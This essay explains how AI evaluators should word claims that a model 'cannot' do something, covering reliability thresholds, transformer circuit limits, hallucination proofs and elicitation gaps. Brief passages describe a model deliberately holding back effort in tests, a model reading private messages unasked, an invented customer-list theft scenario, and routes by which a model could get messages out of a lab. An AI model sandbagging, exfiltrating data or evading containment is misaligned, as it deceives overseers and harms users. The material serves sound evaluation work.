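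Mandelkern's argument uses a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. When asked for the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock, people naturally answer 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because she has no control over where the dart lands. The chance that she is able to hit it also differs from the chance that she will. If there is only an even chance that she throws at all, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from Mandelkern's own judgements, an informal poll and a few speakers of Hindi and French.

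Evaluators mostly want to know about general abilities, so Harding and Sharadin are right to ask for reliability. But Mandelkern's example shows that the word "unable" can mislead. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts lacks the general ability, and a reader told that it is "unable" to do the task may conclude that the next attempt has no chance of success.

*Ability, control, and chance* gives an example closer to software. A machine automatically fires a dart once a minute, and the question is whether it is able to hit the bullseye on its next throw. The machine has no will or effort to appeal to, so we can only investigate how often it hits, under what conditions and by what mechanism. An evaluator can investigate the same things in a model.

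### The agent that cannot try

Some agents would succeed if they tried, but are unable to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A person has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because the sweets look like drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with the person's hands, so they would succeed if they chose to take one. But they are incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that they are able to take one.

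Harding and Sharadin describe a hypothetical model whose safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

In 2017, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person is able to do something if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing by trying that action. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, so the definition is incomplete. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as the action. This avoids the circularity, but it makes a model's ability to do something depend partly on how inclined it is to do it.

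Whether a refusal counts as inability should depend, in practice, on what access people have to the model. Harding and Sharadin note that a small amount of further training easily undoes the usual safety training. If outsiders can download the weights, a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot do the task. If they can only reach the model through a company's website, they may never get more than a refusal. Similarly, a perfect filter on the website would stop the product from delivering the harmful text, although the model could still write it.

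### How often is often enough

"Reliably" still needs a number. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, supply two. They define capability by p, the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds:

- If p is below about 0.023, the model is incapable of solving the problem.
- If p is at least 0.125, the model is capable of solving it.
- If p is in between, the problem is in a "transitional" state.

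The upper number is a success rate of one in eight. The lower number comes from a statistical rule for what to infer when 128 attempts all fail.

Wang and colleagues describe the lower limit as "statistical impossibility", which is misleading. A model with a 2% success rate counts as incapable under this definition, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 128 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%.

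Their own main example shows how easily such a verdict can change. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It is capable of every step, but its chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, far below the limit. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that chance becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the model counts as capable. Someone who could recognise a correct step might not need to train the model. They could repeat each step until it came out right, which would take about 17 tries in total on average.

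Other definitions don't set fixed numbers for single problems. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score, over many questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A capability that does not show may be latent, meaning that prompting or adjusting the model's internal workings can bring it out, or absent, meaning that the model needs training to acquire it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions, and calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Philosophers have made the same point by observing that missing one easy putt doesn't show that a good golfer can't putt.

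Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should choose a theory of capability openly, since a score already depends on one. Most evaluations average the scores, which treats every question as equally informative. Another theory, item response theory, also accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong from weak models, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates.

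A third theory treats capability as a set of skills that a candidate either has or lacks. A candidate with the necessary skills still fails with probability s (a slip), and one without them still succeeds with probability g (a guess). Jo and Wilson warn that these theories come from testing people and treat errors as random. A model's errors often depend on the question's wording, so a "slip" may recur whenever that wording is used. Jo and Wilson offer a form, the Evaluation Card, for recording and justifying such assumptions.

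*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how much succeeding once differs from succeeding consistently. Most people find its 544 questions easy. One example is counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family was developed from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores do not represent easy questions in general.

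The five best of the 18 models they tested gave the following results:

| What the model had to do | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Solve each family at least once | 100% |
| Succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants | 86% on average |

Part of the drop to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop was much larger for some weaker models. One solved nearly every family at least once, but only about 19% of them consistently. Saying that such a model can count the mugs would mislead anyone who planned to rely on it, but "cannot" would also be a poor description.

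Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, so chance does not explain the whole pattern. This supports Jo and Wilson's warning against treating a model's errors as random slips.

How reliably a model must succeed to count as able to do a task depends on what the reader would do with the answer. A pharmacy that wants a model to count pills should reject one that is right 97% of the time. Someone worried that a model could break into a bank should care about a success rate of 1%, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be enough to cause concern.

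### Ability and propensity

An evaluator tests ability by asking for the task outright, but should test propensity, or how often the model does something unasked, by leaving the choice to the model. For example, the evaluator could ask the model to repair a web page and see whether it also reads private messages on the same server.

A model may also try often to read the messages but always fail because it can't get past the password. Its propensity to read the messages is zero, but its propensity to try is high, and a slightly more capable successor might succeed. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting the propensity to try when the practical question is how often a model will do something.

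Propensities can also depend on details of the test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) studies how readily models choose a risky option over a safe one. The evaluators change the order of the options, the wording and the answer format, none of which should matter to a model with a stable attitude to risk. They then make larger changes, such as varying whether the payoff goes to a human user, another model or the model itself, and whether the choice is an abstract bet or a realistic story. A model that is cautious about small bets may not be cautious about large ones, so a claim of low propensity needs stated conditions, as a claim of inability does.

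### Five claims in one sentence

An evaluator who writes "the model won't manage X" could be reporting any of five things:

- Impossibility: no attempt of the stated kind could succeed, because of a proof or because something necessary is missing.
- Inability: under stated conditions, the model does not succeed reliably enough when it tries.
- A low success rate: the model completes X in only a small share of the cases in which somebody asks for it.
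- A low propensity: the model rarely tries to do X of its own accord.
- Low credence: the evaluator thinks it improbable that the model has the ability.

Inability and a low success rate come apart when a model refuses. If it sometimes declines, and never succeeds without trying, then

success rate over all requests = share of requests it attempts × success rate when it tries.

An inability claim in Harding and Sharadin's sense concerns only the last term.

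An invented task shows how the five claims separate. Evaluators build a copy of an online shop on a test server. The model's task is to copy the customer list from that server within two hours, using only a command line. The evaluators decide in advance that a model is able to do this if it succeeds in at least half of the attempts in which it tries. They might then meet any of these cases:

- List missing. Somebody forgot to put the list on the server, and nobody has noticed. The model has done well on similar servers, so the evaluators have a credence of 0.9 that it has the ability. When they ask it only to speed up a slow page, it often goes looking for the list.
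- Lucky guesses. The list is there. The model tries 100 times and succeeds 3 times, always by guessing the administrator's password.
- Frequent refusals. The model refuses 950 of 1,000 requests. It attempts the other 50 and succeeds in 45 of them, which is 90% of its attempts but only 4.5% of the requests.
- Success on request. The model always tries when asked, and succeeds 90% of the time.
- Untested. This is the same model as in the previous case, but the evaluators have not tested it. They know only that it is small, and have a credence of 0.1 that it has the ability.

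In the last four cases, the model never looks for the list unless somebody asks it to. The claims then come out as follows:

| Claim | List missing | Lucky guesses | Frequent refusals | Success on request | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | true | false | false | false | false |
| Inability | true | true | false | false | false |
| Low success rate | true | true | true | false | false |
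| Low propensity | false | true | true | true | true |
| Low credence | false | true | false | false | true |

If a task is impossible under given conditions, the model is unable to do it under those conditions and its success rate is zero. The evaluators may still believe that the model can do it, as in the first case, where they are confident that the model can do something that no model could do. The last two columns describe the same model and differ only in what the evaluators know about it.

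The success rate is low in three of the cases, but a manager deciding on safeguards should respond differently to each. If the list is missing, the result is no evidence about the model's skill, and the evaluators should repair the server and rerun the test. A stronger password would probably stop the model that succeeds by lucky guesses. The model that refuses is the most worrying, because a user who got around its refusals could raise the success rate from 4.5% to about 90% without making the model more skilful.

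## When a claim of impossibility is justified

An evaluator can justify calling a task impossible either by proving that no system of the stated kind could do it or by showing that something the task requires is missing, such as a customer list that nobody put on the test server. A long run of failures isn't enough, because the next attempt might still succeed.

### A proof about transformers

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. According to a well-known argument, there are limits to what such a network can work out if it has to answer immediately.

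One state-tracking task is to work out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of moves, such as "swap the first cup with the fourth". There are only 120 possible orders, so a patient person can do it by updating the order after every move. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that many practical tasks have the same form. One is finding the value of a field in a record after a long run of edits.

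A network can't update the order move by move if there are more moves than layers. Any two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so it could instead combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand moves would take about 10 rounds and a million about 20. The number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, though slowly, while the number of layers stays the same.

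Some tasks have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after a long series of flips of its switch, it is enough to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. This takes the same number of rounds for any series. Mathematicians also know a shortcut for four cups, but not for five. (The rearrangements of four items form what algebra calls a solvable group, and those of five items don't.)

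Complexity theory, the study of what resources computations need, treats such questions in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn zeros and ones into other zeros and ones. A circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. A gate can take any number of inputs and count them, for example by checking whether at least half are ones.
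- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The five-cup problem is in NC¹, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is among the hardest problems there. Anyone who found constant-depth circuits for it could adapt them to every other problem in NC¹, so the two classes would be the same.

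Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, connected this to language models by proving that TC⁰ circuits can simulate a certain kind of transformer. The full argument has four steps:

1. A transformer of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰ (Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem).
2. If the five-cup problem is in TC⁰, then TC⁰ = NC¹ (Barrington's theorem).
3. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ (a conjecture).
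4. Therefore, no transformer of this kind can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length.

"Of this kind" covers several assumptions:

- The number of layers does not grow with the input.
- Each number inside the network has at most some multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the input. Earlier researchers had proved that transformers with infinite precision can carry out any computation, so the theorem needs a limit of this sort. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is even more restrictive when the input is long enough.
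- The small networks inside each layer use little memory.
- The transformer answers without reading anything it has written itself.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the conclusion concerns only perfect solutions, so it doesn't rule out a model that gets nearly every list right. It also applies only to long enough lists and doesn't give the length at which errors must begin. An evaluator therefore can't use the conclusion to explain why a model failed on a list of 40 moves.

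### The unproved step

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have proved step 3. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproven. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed the general limits of TC⁰ as a central open problem and noted that researchers lack strong results even for circuits of depth three.

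AI systems have since settled many old problems in the field, but not this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the company's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products over a grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Merrill and Sabharwal had listed the permanent among the things their transformers cannot compute, again on an unproved assumption. The new proof does not remove that assumption, because circuits of ordinary logic gates may be more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating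 the traditional classes.

An assumption is worth mentioning even when nearly every specialist believes it, because three widely believed assumptions of a similar type were refuted in October 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no method could improve on the exponent 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and also refutes a similar conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note on why people had believed the 3SUM conjecture. The first reason listed is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, but the note adds that this is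 "not mathematical evidence".

OpenAI refuted the third assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which set a minimum on how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that these results have lost their support but are not necessarily false. A proof that TC⁰ = NC¹ would do the same to the claim that "transformers cannot track five cups".

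The refutation also shows that a result about very long inputs may have little bearing on real ones. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

A reader can easily miss the assumption in a summary. The abstract of a later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal opens by calling tasks of this type "provably unsolvable" by transformers that answer immediately, and mentions the conjectures only further on, when describing what extra steps add. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which is about modelling what a student has mastered when each skill builds on earlier ones, is more careful to separate what researchers have proved unconditionally from what remains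 open for TC⁰.

### How intermediate steps remove the limit

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In the cup problem, a model could write down the new order after each move. Each step would then need only the latest order and the next move, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The text works as memory, and the number of steps can grow with the list of moves.

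Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such steps add:

| Intermediate steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | at most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | any problem for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the five-cup problem |
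| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

They found no concrete problem for which log n steps would help. But with about n steps, a transformer can track the cups whether or not TC⁰ = NC¹. The conjecture that the two classes differ matters only for the claim that a transformer needs those steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached the same conclusion about rearrangements of five items.

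This positive result has its own assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal used an idealised form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens), in which the network attends equally to some positions and ignores the rest. They also slightly changed which positions the network can attend to and how it rescales its internal numbers. And they proved only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. So the result undermines the claim that language models in general cannot track the cups, but we would still have to test whether a particular model can.

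An evaluator also can't assume that the limit applies just because no written reasoning is visible. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that add steps without producing text, for instance by running the same layers repeatedly. These steps also increase what a transformer can compute.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

A language model is commonly said to hallucinate when it produces plausible falsehoods. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that, under a particular definition of hallucination, no model can avoid it completely. In their formal world, every question has one correct answer, which a computer could in principle work out, and a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that answer.

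Results of this kind rest on a diagonal argument, which Turing also used for his theorem about whether programs stop. Given any list of models that a computer could print, we number the questions and make up the correct answers. The answer to question 1 can be anything that model 1 doesn't output, the answer to question 2 anything that neither model 1 nor model 2 outputs, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 500 is wrong about every question from the 500th onwards. A computer can find these answers by running the models, so they satisfy the definition.

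The theorem is valid, but it relies on correct answers that are defined to contradict the models. The answer to an ordinary question, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does not depend on what a chatbot says. The theorem also gives no error rate for the questions that people actually ask, an objection that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes in its title. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that are each at least a million words long and never make a mistake that anyone sees.

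Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues raise a different objection in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which is that a model can say it doesn't know. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in an accurate database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it would hallucinate every time it declined to answer, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer, but hardly anyone would call that a hallucination. However, the program would be a poor general assistant. The theorem also still supports the more modest claim that no system can answer every question correctly.

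Kalai and colleagues take the problem seriously. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. They also show that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even if the training data were error-free. But developers can choose different objectives, which wouldn't help them get round a diagonal argument.

Kalai and Vempala use another definition of hallucination. As *Innovation* (2026) describes it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Readers can't tell which definition the claim "hallucination is inevitable" uses unless the writer specifies it.

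Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That is reasonable for a model that people use for every kind of problem, since some question will make it hallucinate. It does not follow that a library's chatbot must hallucinate when it answers questions about opening hours. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and concludes from the theorem that models need external aids such as document search. But a model with a fixed collection of documents is still something a computer can run, so the diagonal argument applies to it too. Document search may well reduce errors, but only tests can show that it does.

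### Missing means

Suppose a report states that a model cannot send messages outside the laboratory because it has no tool for sending them. The reasoning is that a message needs a route out, and the evaluators have listed every route and found that none leads outside. They can check this without measuring the model's skill, and better prompting would not change the result. The lack of any means to do something is therefore a useful basis for a safety claim, especially when nobody is sure how capable the model is.

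An argument that a model cannot get a message out is most likely to fail because its list of possible routes is incomplete. A model without an email tool may still be able to run a program that opens a network connection. It may write to a log file that another program emails to an outside contractor. A staff member may read the model's output and forward it. This last route exists in almost any system that people use, so "the model has no means of transmitting a message itself" is much easier to defend than "the model cannot get a message out".

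A model cannot do a task if the means to do it are missing, but it might be able to if they are only blocked. If the test machine has no network hardware, even a very skilled model can't connect to the network from it. If the machine has the hardware but a password protects the connection, the claim that the model can't connect depends on its ability to get past the password, which the evaluators have to test.

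A claim that a model cannot do something because it lacks the means is also true only while the model's surroundings stay as the report describes them. If somebody installs an email tool, an earlier claim that the model cannot send email is out of date, even though its weights are unchanged. The report should therefore give the date and list the tools and permissions, and somebody has to check the claim again whenever these change. If outsiders can download the weights, the claim covers only the laboratory's own copy, since other people can connect their copies to any tools they like.

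A model may also have too little of a resource, such as output tokens. Suppose the list of cup moves has 100,000 entries, and the operator stops the model after 2,000 tokens. The model then can't write down the order after every move, but it might still solve the task by running a short program, if it has a tool for that. Someone could also add what the model lacks. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, has the model read each event separately, and adds a layer that tracks the exact state.

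### A check for reviewers

A reviewer who finds the word "impossible", or a "cannot" that seems to mean the same, can ask four questions:

- What exactly has somebody proved, or what exactly is missing?
- Which system does this apply to: the weights alone, or the model with its tools and step limit?
- What assumptions does it rest on, including unproved ones?
- Does the system that people will use meet those assumptions?

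Suppose a draft report on a shop's AI assistant says, "The assistant cannot keep an accurate stock count over a long log of deliveries and sales, because transformers provably cannot track state." The proof is about rearranging five items, whereas a stock count only requires adding and subtracting, which constant-depth circuits can do for lists of any length. The proof also covers only transformers that answer immediately, but this assistant writes out its reasoning and can use a spreadsheet. Even for the five items, the conclusion would depend on an unproved conjecture. The assistant may still be bad at counting stock, and the reviewer should ask for test results to find out.

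## What follows from a model's failed attempts

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 50 long logs of deliveries and sales, and the stock count comes out wrong every time. If the counts had been right, there would be little doubt that the assistant can keep an accurate count, because it would have done so. The 50 failures show only that it didn't do so in those tests. To conclude that it cannot, the manager needs further premises, for example that the instructions were clear and the spreadsheet tool worked.

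### One success against many failures

Showing that a model lacks an ability takes more evidence than showing that it has one. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. An evaluator can prove this by finding one such set. The evaluator could disprove it only by showing that the model fails under every set, and nobody can test every prompt, tool and computing budget.

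*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Other researchers then gave the model a new scaffold, the program that passes instructions to a model, runs its commands and returns the results. With the new scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the bugs at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts, so the original 5% was far below what the model could do.

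Successes also need careful interpretation. A single success proves that the model was able to do the task on that occasion, under the tested conditions, but it may have been a fluke. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, guard against flukes in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts.

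A success may also prove less than the name of the test suggests. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, AI agents change real software and automatic tests judge the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined changes that had passed and reports in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Passing the tests therefore did not show that the agents could do the maintainers' work.

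Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. They are right about an unqualified "cannot", which covers anything anyone might try later. But they are too pessimistic about a claim with stated conditions, such as "not within two hours, using only a command line", because evaluators can test exactly those conditions as often as they like. They also accept that tests could in principle show that people cannot misuse a current model in a particular way, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities.

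### The premises of an inability argument

Developers make inability arguments in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause some unacceptable outcome. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe four steps that evaluators usually follow:

1. They work out which abilities the harm would require and how these depend on one another.
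2. They choose tasks that measure those abilities.
3. They run the tasks and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model can solve it.
4. They combine these estimates into a probability that the model has the ability they are worried about.

Most evaluators never draw up the map of abilities or assign explicit probabilities, so readers of their reports have to reconstruct the argument before they can check it.

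The argument holds only if the tasks represent the real ability. In the invented test, a model tries to copy a shop's customer list from a server, using a command line. A real thief could instead write to an employee and ask for the password, so a model that fails on the command line might still make the theft easy. The tasks also have to be realistic. If the evaluators' server has the latest security updates and the real shop's server doesn't, the model's failures are weak evidence that it would fail against the shop. Balesni and colleagues expect realism to be hardest to achieve in tasks that involve other people, large systems or long stretches of time.

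A second premise is that elicitation was adequate, meaning that the evaluators got close to the model's best performance or know how far below it they were. Balesni and colleagues recommend using an up-to-date scaffold, repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and training it further on examples of good solutions. This training can itself hide an ability. In their example, a model could solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If all the examples show derivations, the model will try fewer simulations, and its score may fall if simulation was its stronger method. A model may also deliberately hold back effort in a test, which would make its failures poor evidence of what it can do.

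How much elicitation is adequate depends on who might use the model and what they could do to it. In its guidelines, METR (2024) aims for a score that reflects what people could achieve with plausible improvements to the finished model. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart compare the evaluators with potential attackers. Evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a state could. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights.

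If the developer publishes the weights, the attackers include everyone who later invents a better method. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research doubts that any developer could imitate "the entirety of the ML research community" in a test, and suggests forecasting and monitoring improvements instead. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, so that others know what the developer did and did not test.

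The last premise is that the evaluators combined the results correctly. Suppose copying the customer list takes three steps, and the model completes each step in 30% of separate tests. Multiplying gives 0.3³, or 2.7%, for the whole theft. But this assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. If the prompts that get the model through the first step also get it through the other two, the true figure could be as high as 30%. The calculation also assumes there is only one route. A second, independent route of the same difficulty would raise the 2.7% to 5.3%.

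Evaluators can sometimes avoid all these premises by showing that a model lacks the means to do a task. Balesni and colleagues mention that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can tell that it cannot process audio. They add that this kind of argument is harder to make for more autonomous systems, which might acquire the missing means themselves.

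### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what one group of evaluators draws out of a model and what someone with better methods could. A common cause is stopping the model too early, because evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use per attempt.

In the cybersecurity tests reported in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit on tokens per task from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

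A low token limit affects long tasks most. In AISI's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the results look as if the model lacks the skill for tasks of that length. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

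A single longer attempt is affordable, but repeating many tasks many times is expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt at a 50-million-token limit. In that study, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

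McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields by running six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they told the model after each submission whether it was right. An attempt succeeded if any answer was correct or, on HealthBench, if the best answer scored highly enough. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from the typical published level to the larger one, and the average gain from allowing more than one submission. The two gains overlap because extra submissions also use tokens.

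| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Points gained from the larger limit | Points gained from further submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
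| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The last two rows show that when raising one limit stops improving scores, a different change can still help a great deal. Evaluators who raised only the token limit on HealthBench would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the models had reached their ceiling, but letting the models answer again added 14 points.

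The small gains on software tasks also depend on the starting point, because evaluators already set generous token limits for these tasks. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of this gain falls within the range that evaluators already use, so an evaluator working at the bottom of that range would miss it.

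METR's experiments suggest that competent evaluators may already get nearly as much out of a model as they could with other readily available tools. METR normally uses simple, general scaffolds, and critics suspected that commercial coding tools would get more out of the same models. METR (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither tool gave its model a significantly longer time horizon than METR's own scaffolds did. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

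An older experiment by METR (2024) supports the same conclusion. On 195 tasks, OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR's researchers then raised it to 38% by working on prompts, tools and a system for choosing among possible actions, but this gain was too small to be statistically significant. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. These results suggest that a careless set-up can easily leave a model far below its best performance, and that it's much harder to improve on a careful one.

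AISI's results show this may not hold for cybersecurity, or for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that the success rates of all ten models on a set of short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Researchers have also been poor at predicting where such curves will flatten. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls that everyone working on METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, expected scores to level off quickly as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising with more data.

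Evaluators can therefore make failures more informative by plotting success against the number of tokens used. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models they tested stopped improving well short of the goal. That is much better evidence of inability than failure at a single low token limit, although a better scaffold might still raise the curve.

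### An audit of academic claims

Some of the most widely read claims about what AI cannot do come from academic papers, whose authors often have less access to new models than a government institute does. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in such papers lag behind the best ones available. They published the audit in May and revised its figures in September.

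Two researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that mentioned language models. A language model read the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law or coding. It could also read the full text of 4,766 of them. The researchers checked the language model's judgements against a sample they coded by hand.

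Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time.

| Finding | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance behind the best available model | 10.45 points | 12,668 |
| The same, among papers that state when they ran their tests | 3.52 points | 746 |
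| Growth of the gap per year | 4.07 points | 12,242 |
| Full texts that give a testing date | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Full texts on reasoning models that disclose whether reasoning was on | 21.2% | 524 |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general (estimate) | 52.5% | 18,565 |

A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the distance between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. When a paper gave no testing date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, and other assumptions put the median gap anywhere from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Many papers also named only "ChatGPT", which they treated as the old GPT-3.5 in their main analysis. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the typical paper tests models behind the frontier, but weaker evidence of how far behind they are.

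Gringras and Salahshoor describe how a paper could mislead people. In their example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor believes it. The experiment may have been sound, but the claim leaves out which model was tested and that it had no tools or web search.

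They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no significant difference. But the lag still weakens negative conclusions more. A model's successors can usually do what it could, although AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. An old model's failure is much weaker evidence about what its successors can do.

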